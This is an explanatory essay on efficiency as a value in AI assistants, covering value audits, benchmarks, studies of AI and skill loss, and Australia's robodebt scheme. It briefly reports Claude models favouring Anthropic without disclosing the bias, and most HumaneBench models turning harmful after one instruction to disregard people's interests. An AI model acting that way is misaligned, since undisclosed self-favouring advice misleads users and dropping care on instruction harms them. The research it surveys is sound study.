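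Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, used newer models and a different analysis. It covered 309,815 conversations, split equally among three Claude models and 20 languages, which The Decoder reports came from two weeks in May. The researchers condensed the earlier list to 339 values, grouped those that tend to appear together, and arranged the groups along four scales, including depth to brevity and warmth to rigour.

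Efficiency was among the strongest values at the rigour end of the scale, along with accuracy and transparency, rather than being grouped with brevity. The labelling model's "efficiency" category may therefore be closer to precise, businesslike work than to haste. If so, the 6.6% in the earlier study may include many replies that were efficient without being especially short or quick.

The three models also differed after the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Opus 4.7 leaned towards depth, while the slightly older Opus 4.6 leaned towards brevity. Replies in English leaned towards depth and those in Arabic towards brevity. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales together account for only 15% of that variation. Still, a person who changes model or asks in another language may get briefer or more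 thorough replies without having chosen them. Anthropic writes that the differences arose in ways it "didn't deliberately choose" and that it doesn't yet know which of them are desirable.

### Do models from different companies favour different values?

Outsiders can't see companies' conversations in this way, so they usually write test questions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as keeping to the task and improving a business. Where developers' written rules left room for interpretation, OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to favour efficiency. Claude favoured ethical responsibility and Google's Gemini favoured emotional depth. The pattern was more mixed for other values, including business effectiveness and personal well-being.

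*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests models as agents that carry out tasks, instead emphasises their similarities. Models from several companies ranked values in broadly the same order, with some differences particular to each model. This is compatible with the stress test's results, because models that share most of their priorities can still differ when two of those priorities conflict. The stress test consisted entirely of such conflicts, so it exaggerates the differences between models, but conflicts are also where defaults matter most. Someone choosing an assistant for the housing office would find it more useful to know what a model does when speed and care conflict than to know that it rates both highly.

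Asking a model about its priorities is less informative. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, had 75 models rank six qualities of a well-functioning AI, including performance, ethics and social good, and compared their rankings with those of 376 people. Most models put the qualities in the same order as the people did, although some exaggerated the gaps between them. Lau and colleagues stress that these answers describe an ideal AI and may not match what a model does. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gave models everyday tasks that required a decision and looked for values such as environmentalism and charity in the results. The models often differed from people and from one another.

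A careful reading of a model's answer can miss a value that affected it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude models slightly favoured Anthropic in tasks such as assessing a job offer. In some tasks they mentioned the conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the answer was biased. An auditor labelling the values in such a reply might well record "transparency". The researchers chose tasks partly because they revealed bias in Claude, so the comparison with other models may be unfair to it. Newer models generally showed less bias.

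An auditor could look for hidden preferences by changing one detail of a request and checking whether the answer changes. To test for a preference for efficiency, the auditor might vary how much time the user has. If an assistant writes the same instant draft for a user with five minutes and a user with all week, it is probably following a default rather than responding to the user's need.

That test would still show only how the assistant behaves, which is not enough to establish an embodied value. Replies alone can't show what the designers intended, which matters to van de Poel and Kroes, or what people can do with the replies, which matters to Klenk. A reply full of warnings may express caution and still let a hurried officer send the letter unread. Audits of expressed values are therefore most useful for finding patterns of behaviour that need further investigation.

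### Tests of respect for users' time and choices

Some newer tests check whether assistants show behaviours that the tests' makers consider good for people. HumaneBench, from a group called Building Humane Technology, scores models on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and enabling meaningful choices. According to Built In, a technology news site, the test covers 15 models and 800 scenarios. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but that 10 of the 15 turned harmful after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. That result shows how easily someone can override good behaviour, not what an assistant does by default.

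*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) examines whether an assistant supports its users' agency, for instance by leaving important decisions to them and encouraging them to learn. It argues that clicks of approval are too superficial a measure of human benefit, but concedes that some users may prefer assistants that score badly.

The largest test of this kind includes criteria from both. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations with ten current models, using 809 criteria from 26 sources. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six messages, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether a given behaviour had occurred. A model passed if it showed a helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

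| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models did well when the user needed information or protection and badly when the user would have benefited from doing some of the work. They were especially poor at ending a conversation, and met a criterion against inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of conversations. This may be less worrying if the criterion counts a polite offer of further help as an invitation. Still, the result suggests that assistants that save people effort on each task may also be taking up more of their attention.

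These percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The simulated user had instructions to draw out a failure and keep trying, and when the team's own experts rated 86 conversations, they found significant or extreme pressure in 61. The judging is also open to question. GPT-5.6 Luna both marked the test and took it, and it came second. Its place may be deserved, since a majority of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But on one of the criteria from HumaneBench, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% of the time.

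One test conversation shows why experts might disagree. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a safe but stagnant job against an offer that meant moving away from family and friends. The assistant suggested a way to compare the two. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the assistant replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the assistant made a choice that belonged to the user. Somebody who has already considered the arguments and wants a verdict might call it good service. The criterion is based on a preference for reflection over quick answers, just as a one-second target is based on a preference for speed, and its makers also have to defend it.

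Efficiency was the second most common value that Claude's users stated, which complicates the claim that AI companies impose it. Many people clearly want it. But users stated it in only 2.6% of the conversations, which is weak evidence that everyone else wanted the quickest route. Someone who asks for efficiency when writing an advertisement also may not want it when deciding whether to leave home.

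*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' long-term well-being, proposes asking consenting users days or weeks later how things turned out. Someone who had demanded a verdict on a job offer could then say whether they were glad they got one. If most such people were glad, the test's makers would have reason to change the criterion.

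## What do people gain and lose when an assistant saves them effort?

The models in ImpactBench did worst on learning and skill development, but the test only examined what they wrote to a simulated user. To learn how an assistant affects real people, researchers have to measure how well people work with it and how well they manage without it afterwards. Several teams have now done this, mostly with programmers and students.

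### How much time do people save?

Early trials mostly found large productivity gains. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) summarises several in which, with AI assistance, call centre workers resolved 15% more issues, consultants completed 12.2% more tasks, and developers at large software companies produced 26.8% more, measured by code changes and similar units. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT, found that programmers using GitHub's AI coding tool finished a set exercise 55.8% faster than a group without it.

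Less experienced and lower-skilled workers tended to gain the most. This is a good argument for these tools, because they helped the people who found the work hardest. But when researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those with higher revenue did better and those with lower revenue did worse.

Counting code changes has the same weakness as counting letters, because AI can raise the count by making code longer or by encouraging people to split one job into several. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by setting the tasks in advance. They asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers then decided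 at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers were working on large projects that they already knew very well and that had strict standards, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025.

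It is also no longer current. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which the team began in August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten of the original developers, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

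The researchers think the true saving was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Pielot and Rello had a similar problem when many people refused to keep their phones silent for a week. Once people rely on a convenience, it is hard to find anyone who will go without it, which makes it hard to measure how much it helps.

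*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a 6% speed-up from AI overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations seem to have been too high but not baseless.

People's own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people take on extra tasks once those tasks take less effort.

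Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 building data dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The researcher has done 140 hours' worth of work in 40, which is 3.5 times the old speed. But if the dashboards make the week's results 20% more useful, the value of the week's work is only 1.2 times what it was.

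Even the lower figures are open to doubt, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Still, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, but some of these people may value the ease as well as the speed. Someone can reasonably prefer an hour of light work to fifty minutes of hard work, though that choice would count as a loss if only time were measured.

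The tools also keep improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

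### Who does the remaining work?

Time that one person saves can become work for someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million records of code changes, task lists and meetings to follow 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise in proportion. Where programmers used AI agents, code review by colleagues became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

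One designer who didn't know how to program had just submitted code to a company's product, and said it only needed an engineer's review. The change took the designer almost no effort, but the engineer had to check code that its author may not have been able to explain.

This designer was one of 15 user-experience (UX) professionals studied in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026). UX professionals plan how people will use a product. The researchers held workshops with the participants in mid-2025 and interviewed 14 of them afterwards. The participants worked in the United States, Canada and South Korea, and most had several years' experience.

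Efficiency was these users' main reason for using AI. One said it had made them "10 times better" but also complained that the tools needed constant checking and adjustment. Another described "hidden trials", the uncounted failed attempts that come before a usable answer. Few could say how much time they had saved. When anyone measured AI's effect, they often counted sign-ups and downloads, which show how many people have a tool without showing whether it helps them.

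Participants also weighed the saved time against their skills and their jobs. The designer who had submitted the code feared "losing my core skills" and looking easy to replace after automating so much of the work. An intern wondered which "muscles" designers were no longer using. Another participant expected people who don't use AI to lose their jobs to people who do. Someone who thinks AI is weakening their skills but expects to lose their job without it has a reason to keep using it.

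Some workers did not freely choose to use AI. One manager said that some colleagues objected to it on ethical grounds and that "we literally have to push them to use it". Two designers worried about the people who write the text in their products, because language models threatened that job more directly than their own.

We can't infer how common these worries are from fifteen people, some of whom the researchers already knew, and their comments about losing skills express a fear, not a measured loss. But the worries are still telling. These people didn't accept speed and ease as a sufficient reason in their own work, even though part of their job is to make products quick and easy for others.

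### The argument against frictionless AI

In the *Communications Psychology* article *Against frictionless AI*, psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that some effort is worth keeping. They define friction as the difficulty people experience while pursuing a goal, often with some frustration and feedback about what they got wrong.

Zohar and colleagues argue that effort sometimes attracts people, partly because of what it gives them in return, and the first benefit they discuss is learning. People and other animals usually take the easiest route to what they want, which seems to count against this argument. But people also run marathons and do crosswords, so effort must sometimes appeal to them.

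*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* draws on research by the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork into "desirable difficulties", which are conditions that make practice harder but help people remember what they learn and apply it to new problems. It lists the usual examples: spreading out practice, mixing different kinds of problem, trying to produce an answer before seeing one, and recalling facts from memory. Study that feels easy often leads learners to overestimate how much they know. When an assistant supplies a finished explanation, the learner only has to read it, and misses the practice of producing an answer and recalling facts.

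Zohar and colleagues also connect effort to meaning. They cite experiments in which people saw more purpose in pointless tasks when researchers made the tasks harder, and wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose from an AI. These results are less convincing than those on learning, because feeling that a task has a purpose doesn't give it one. Someone who is proud of a bad paragraph because it took all morning may be wrong about its quality. People who say they prefer ease still rate a life of engaged effort as better and more admirable. That finding is harder to dismiss, because pride in their own work can't explain it.

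Effort may also be a habit. People tend to persevere more when they are rewarded for how they work and not only for what they produce. Zohar and colleagues therefore fear a vicious circle in which people try less because a machine's work looks better than theirs, get worse from lack of practice, and then depend on the machine even more.

More effort is not always better. One proposal is an inverted U, in which moderate difficulty helps and extreme difficulty overwhelms people. The accompanying example is a mountain that one person climbs on foot while others take a chairlift. The idea is sensible, but the curve has no units, so a designer can't use it to decide how much work to leave to the user. The best amount for a student may also be far too much for somebody who is ill or in a hurry.

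Zohar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companionship. They compare loneliness to hunger or pain, an unpleasant signal that makes people ring a friend or accept an invitation. An AI companion that relieves the feeling could also remove the reason to act on it. We learn from friends who disagree with us and need things at inconvenient times, whereas AI companions tend to agree with whatever we say. Relief may not stop people from acting in practice, though. Somebody who takes a painkiller can still go to the dentist, and a person who feels less lonely might find it easier to ring a friend. Zohar and colleagues accept that it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends.

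### What happens when the help stops?

If an assistant does the part of the work that teaches people something, they should do well while they have the assistant and badly once they lose it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

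KQED reports on a study in which some students practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version of the same model, which was instructed to protect their learning by giving hints instead of answers. The ordinary version raised practice results by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. But in a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

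The tutor's designers prevented most of the harm by changing what the assistant did by default. But they didn't produce any extra learning, even though a school that looked only at the practice results would have considered the tutor a great success.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a newer model and tested whether people would also give up sooner. In their first experiment, American adults solved 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning and everyone got three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

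That comparison was biased against the AI group. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment with a test beforehand. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the group without AI solved 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

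The better experiment found a much smaller loss after a session of about 15 minutes. It is decent evidence that people did worse without the assistant, but weak evidence that AI users as a whole gave up sooner. Participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, so they lost no money by skipping a fraction problem. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a similar pattern.

People's results varied with how they had used the assistant. About 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well in the first test. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions to begin with.

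### Learning a new skill on the job

The most relevant experiment for adults at work is by Shen and Tamkin, who did the research with Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks as fast as they could with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who used AI scored 17% lower on the quiz than those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which is good practice for checking code that an AI has written. The average time saved with AI was too small to distinguish from chance, because some programmers spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without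 it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
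| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last rows look almost the same for most of the session, since the assistant wrote the code in both cases, but people in the last row also spent about four and a half minutes asking questions. There were only two of them, so their 86% could be luck, and nobody assigned people to these habits. Still, the table suggests that people can let an assistant write their code and still understand it. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from agents, which require fewer questions.

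Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how convenient it was to get help. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. One group got no help. The others could click a button to reveal the position of one object, for a deduction of either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, where a solved puzzle earned one point. People asked for help about twice as often when the deduction was smaller, an average of 6.67 times compared with 3.33.

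After the button disappeared, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had paid the low price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid the high price and 92 for those who had never had help. Most of the other comparisons between the groups are too weak to rely on. Individuals who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. How often they asked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this.

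Help can also teach people more than they would learn without it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% and those who got no help improved by 1.85%. The help consisted of worked solutions, which show the steps to an answer, and people still have to follow those steps and then try the next problem.

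All these tests came soon after the practice and mostly measured a failure to learn something new, so they don't show whether an experienced lawyer or programmer loses a skill through years of using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study associates with AI was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The contests may have selected people who used AI to practise more rather than less. Nobody assigned these people to use AI, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

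*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover far more people, but show them using skills they already have. Nobody has yet shown that AI is making a whole profession less skilled, and the data most companies collect wouldn't reveal it if it were happening.

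### Which effort is worth keeping?

One way to judge whether an assistant helps someone by saving them effort is to ask whether they will later need what the effort would have taught them. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses nothing by letting the assistant write the code, and saves four and a half minutes, but one who has to maintain that code for a year will probably lose more time than that on the first bug.

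The tasks in the housing office also differ in how much the officer learns from doing them. Typing an address teaches the officer nothing, however often they do it. Checking a rent account against a tenant's story teaches a new officer how rent disputes arise, but an officer who has done it 500 times has little left to learn from it. Zohar and colleagues similarly think that people late in their careers can use AI to save time, while younger people need to struggle first.

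Age is only a rough guide, however, because what matters is whether someone is new to the task. Most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years' experience, but the library was new to them, and they too learned less with AI. In the workplace studies, the least experienced people gained most from AI. The people whose output an assistant improves most are therefore often the ones with the most left to learn, and an employer who looks only at output won't notice that they are learning less.

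People also can't always tell when they are learning. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes how clear, well-phrased answers lead learners to mistake ease of reading for understanding. Similarly, the developers in METR's study felt faster while they were working more slowly. But Shen and Tamkin's participants correctly reported learning more when they worked without AI.

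A sceptic could answer that people raised similar worries about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken people's memories, but few of us would give up writing for a better memory. Zohar and colleagues consider a version of this objection involving washing machines and spellcheckers. They reply that AI takes over intellectual and creative work, not just physical or clerical work, and that it removes useful difficulty along with the tedious kind.

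Writing and calculators also took over mental work, but someone with a calculator still has to decide what to add up. Someone with an assistant can go from a vague request to a finished letter without deciding what it should say. Even the older tools had drawbacks. In Plato's Phaedrus, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken memory, and an essay in The Baffler argues that he was partly right, since we probably can't remember as much as people who relied on oral tradition. Most of us think the exchange was worth it because books keep what we forget.

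Whether it is worth letting AI save people effort depends partly on whether they will still need the skill they stop practising. For now they often do. In a Harvard Business School study that O'Reilly describes, 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their expertise. It helped everybody equally with ideas, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than experts at carrying them out. As models improve, more tasks will need no checking. A housing officer may eventually have no more need to draft an eviction letter than a bank clerk has to add up figures by hand. But if the drafts still contain mistakes, a trainee who sends every one unchecked will not learn to catch the errors, and that is the skill tenants most need somebody to have.

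## Who pays when institutions automate for speed and cost?

When a housing office sends a tenant a careless letter written by an AI assistant, the office saves time and the tenant has to sort out the mistake. The Australian government did something similar on a national scale between 2015 and 2019, when it automated the recovery of welfare payments under a scheme that became known as robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how this happened and made 57 recommendations.

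### A plan to save A$1.7 billion

Australia bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and some make mistakes. The inquiry's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the government used to look for these mistakes. Officials compared recipients' reports with employers' tax records and picked out about 20,000 files a year that seemed most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details of each payment.

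In 2015 the government adopted measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through a new way of handling these mismatches. The Department of Human Services would examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year of records as before. It would do nearly all of this online, with as few staff as possible. In late 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year.

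### How averaging created false debts

Employers told the tax office how much they had paid someone and over what period, but they could give the period as the whole financial year. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, the department's system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system then compared each averaged amount with what the person had reported for that fortnight and treated any excess as unreported income.

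Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. They report everything correctly, but the employer reports that the job lasted the full year.

average = (13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) ÷ 26 = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Apparently undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | Not claiming benefits |
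| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The system therefore calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The person then appears to have been overpaid by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. The department could add a 10% penalty and bill the person A$6,077.50, even though they owe nothing.

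If the employer had given the right dates, the calculation would have put A$2,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the others, producing no debt. Someone with irregular shifts could get a false debt even with the right dates. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same rules, a person on benefits all year who earned A$2,600 in one fortnight and didn't report it would average only A$100 a fortnight and would seem to owe nothing.

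Averaging works for people with steady pay, which many people who need benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. That result should have stopped anyone from treating the averages as proof, although it doesn't show how large the differences were.

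MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* presents robodebt as a failed AI application that put efficiency first. The point about efficiency is fair, but robodebt was an automated calculation, not machine learning, and its central step was simple division. A machine learning model might have guessed people's fortnightly earnings better, but it could not have determined them from an annual total alone, because many different patterns of work add up to, for example, A$26,000 a year. The law required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

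### How the work moved to recipients

Under the old system, officers had to find evidence of a debt before demanding money. Robodebt required recipients to prove that they didn't owe it. Recipients were less able to get the evidence, because an officer could legally require an employer to produce records, whereas a former employee could only ask. Some employers were unhelpful or had gone out of business. The department was asking about earnings up to five years old, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

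Suppose an officer needs two hours to get the records for one case, and a recipient needs six. If the department shifts this task to recipients, it saves 200 hours over 100 cases, while recipients spend 600. A manager who counts only staff time will report a large gain in efficiency, even though the total work has tripled.

The department also made it hard for people to get help. According to the Royal Commission, staff drew on "behavioural insights" when they left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, so that people would have to respond online. This deliberate friction saved the department time but burdened recipients.

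In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients didn't respond. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people thought their dealings with the welfare agency were long over. The system averaged the income of those who didn't respond. Others confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, but weren't warned that the system would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

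The department reported that about 80% of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80% included any false debts that averaging produced.

### What the scheme cost

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials calculated payments wouldn't change. In early 2017, after the media had reported many wrong debts, ministers defended the scheme and officials misled the Ombudsman who was investigating it. The government didn't stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after two recipients had taken it to the Federal Court.

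The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the savings target as A$4.7 billion, which is higher than the 2015 figure because later budgets extended the scheme. The scheme saved A$406 million. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister Bill Shorten quoted the inquiry's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to run and wind back, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million. The department spent part of that money on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, work that automation was supposed to remove.

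These figures leave out the harm to recipients. The Royal Commission knew that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's findings, the responsible minister knew by July 2017 of at least two of these deaths where the family had named the scheme as a factor.

The savings target helps to explain why officials hid the legal problem instead of fixing it, because checking each case properly would have required the staff time the scheme was meant to save. But efficiency doesn't explain everything that happened. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It referred neither to prosecutors, because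 there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

Other governments have had similar disputes. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits, including one over Dutch childcare benefits that ended with the government's resignation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Arkansas over a scoring tool that sharply cut the hours of care people received at home. Researchers who collect disputes will find systems that went wrong, so we can't tell from these papers how often automated decisions work well.

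### Four aspects of speed

A public office can be fast in several ways, and their effects differ. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes between a decision's duration, its timing, its frequency and "lived time", meaning how people experience the speed at which others judge them. Susser argues that speed is neither neutral nor automatically good, but doesn't claim that it is always bad.

Duration, the time it takes to reach a decision, matters because the behaviour being judged also takes time. In Susser's example, a post on social media looks like a death threat until later messages show that the writer is joking with a friend who lured him to a surprise party. A moderator who waits can see that the post is a joke. Waiting wouldn't have helped with robodebt, since the earnings were already years old. The older reviews were more reliable because officers used the extra time to ask for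 evidence. When an office already has the evidence, as when it renews a parking permit for somebody who hasn't moved, an instant decision may do no harm.

Timing is when a decision is made. A welfare agency can check a claim before paying it, or pay first and check later. Susser worries that fast systems will make prevention the default, as when a bank's software halts a suspicious payment. An early check catches a mistake while the claimant still has the payslip, but if the check itself is wrong, the claimant may have no money for food that week. Robodebt had the opposite problem, because the department questioned many people after they no longer had the records they needed to answer.

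Frequency is how often someone is judged. More frequent checks for speeding simply catch more speeding, but Susser argues that frequent checks change an overall assessment of a person. Suppose a tenant paid rent late in March and caught up in April. If the housing office scored tenants' reliability once a year, in December, the tenant would look fine. If it scored them every day, it could refuse the same tenant a bigger flat in March, before they had a chance to catch up.

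In an admittedly speculative discussion of lived time, Susser suggests that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept or challenge it. The evidence from robodebt supports this. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and some people first heard of their debts from debt collectors. A calculation that took the department almost no time could leave a recipient searching for payslips from several years earlier. Susser calls this kind of shift "displacement", in which a faster decision moves burdens to another part of the process.

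### A bank's voice bot

Private companies can also count their savings too early. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

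The bank treated fewer calls to its staff as proof that it needed fewer staff, and 45 people nearly lost their jobs. This mistake was much smaller than robodebt, and it doesn't show that the voice bot worked badly, since some callers may have got answers sooner. The workers also had a union that could challenge the figures, and they won within weeks. Robodebt's recipients mostly faced the department alone, and it kept averaging incomes even after tribunal members had set aside individual debts.

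### When faster decisions help claimants

Slow decisions harm people too. Susser notes that one purpose of America's speedy-trial rules is to protect defendants who may be in custody while they wait. Robodebt's victims have also waited a long time for compensation. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

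Most claimants can choose how to claim. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of between A$350 and A$1,750, or an individual assessment that could bring up to A$50,000 for a personal injury. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the department began its mass mailing. This is also a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the claimants make it themselves, and someone who needs A$1,000 now can reasonably choose the less accurate fixed payment.

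Speed can matter even more for a first claim. Suppose 100 people are entitled to a benefit and have no other income. A slow office takes six weeks to decide and wrongly refuses one of them. A fast system decides the same day but wrongly refuses four. An appeal takes 12 weeks and always succeeds.

| | Waiting for a decision | Waiting for appeals | Total weeks without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow office | 100 × 6 = 600 | 1 × 12 = 12 | 612 |
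| Fast system | 0 | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 |

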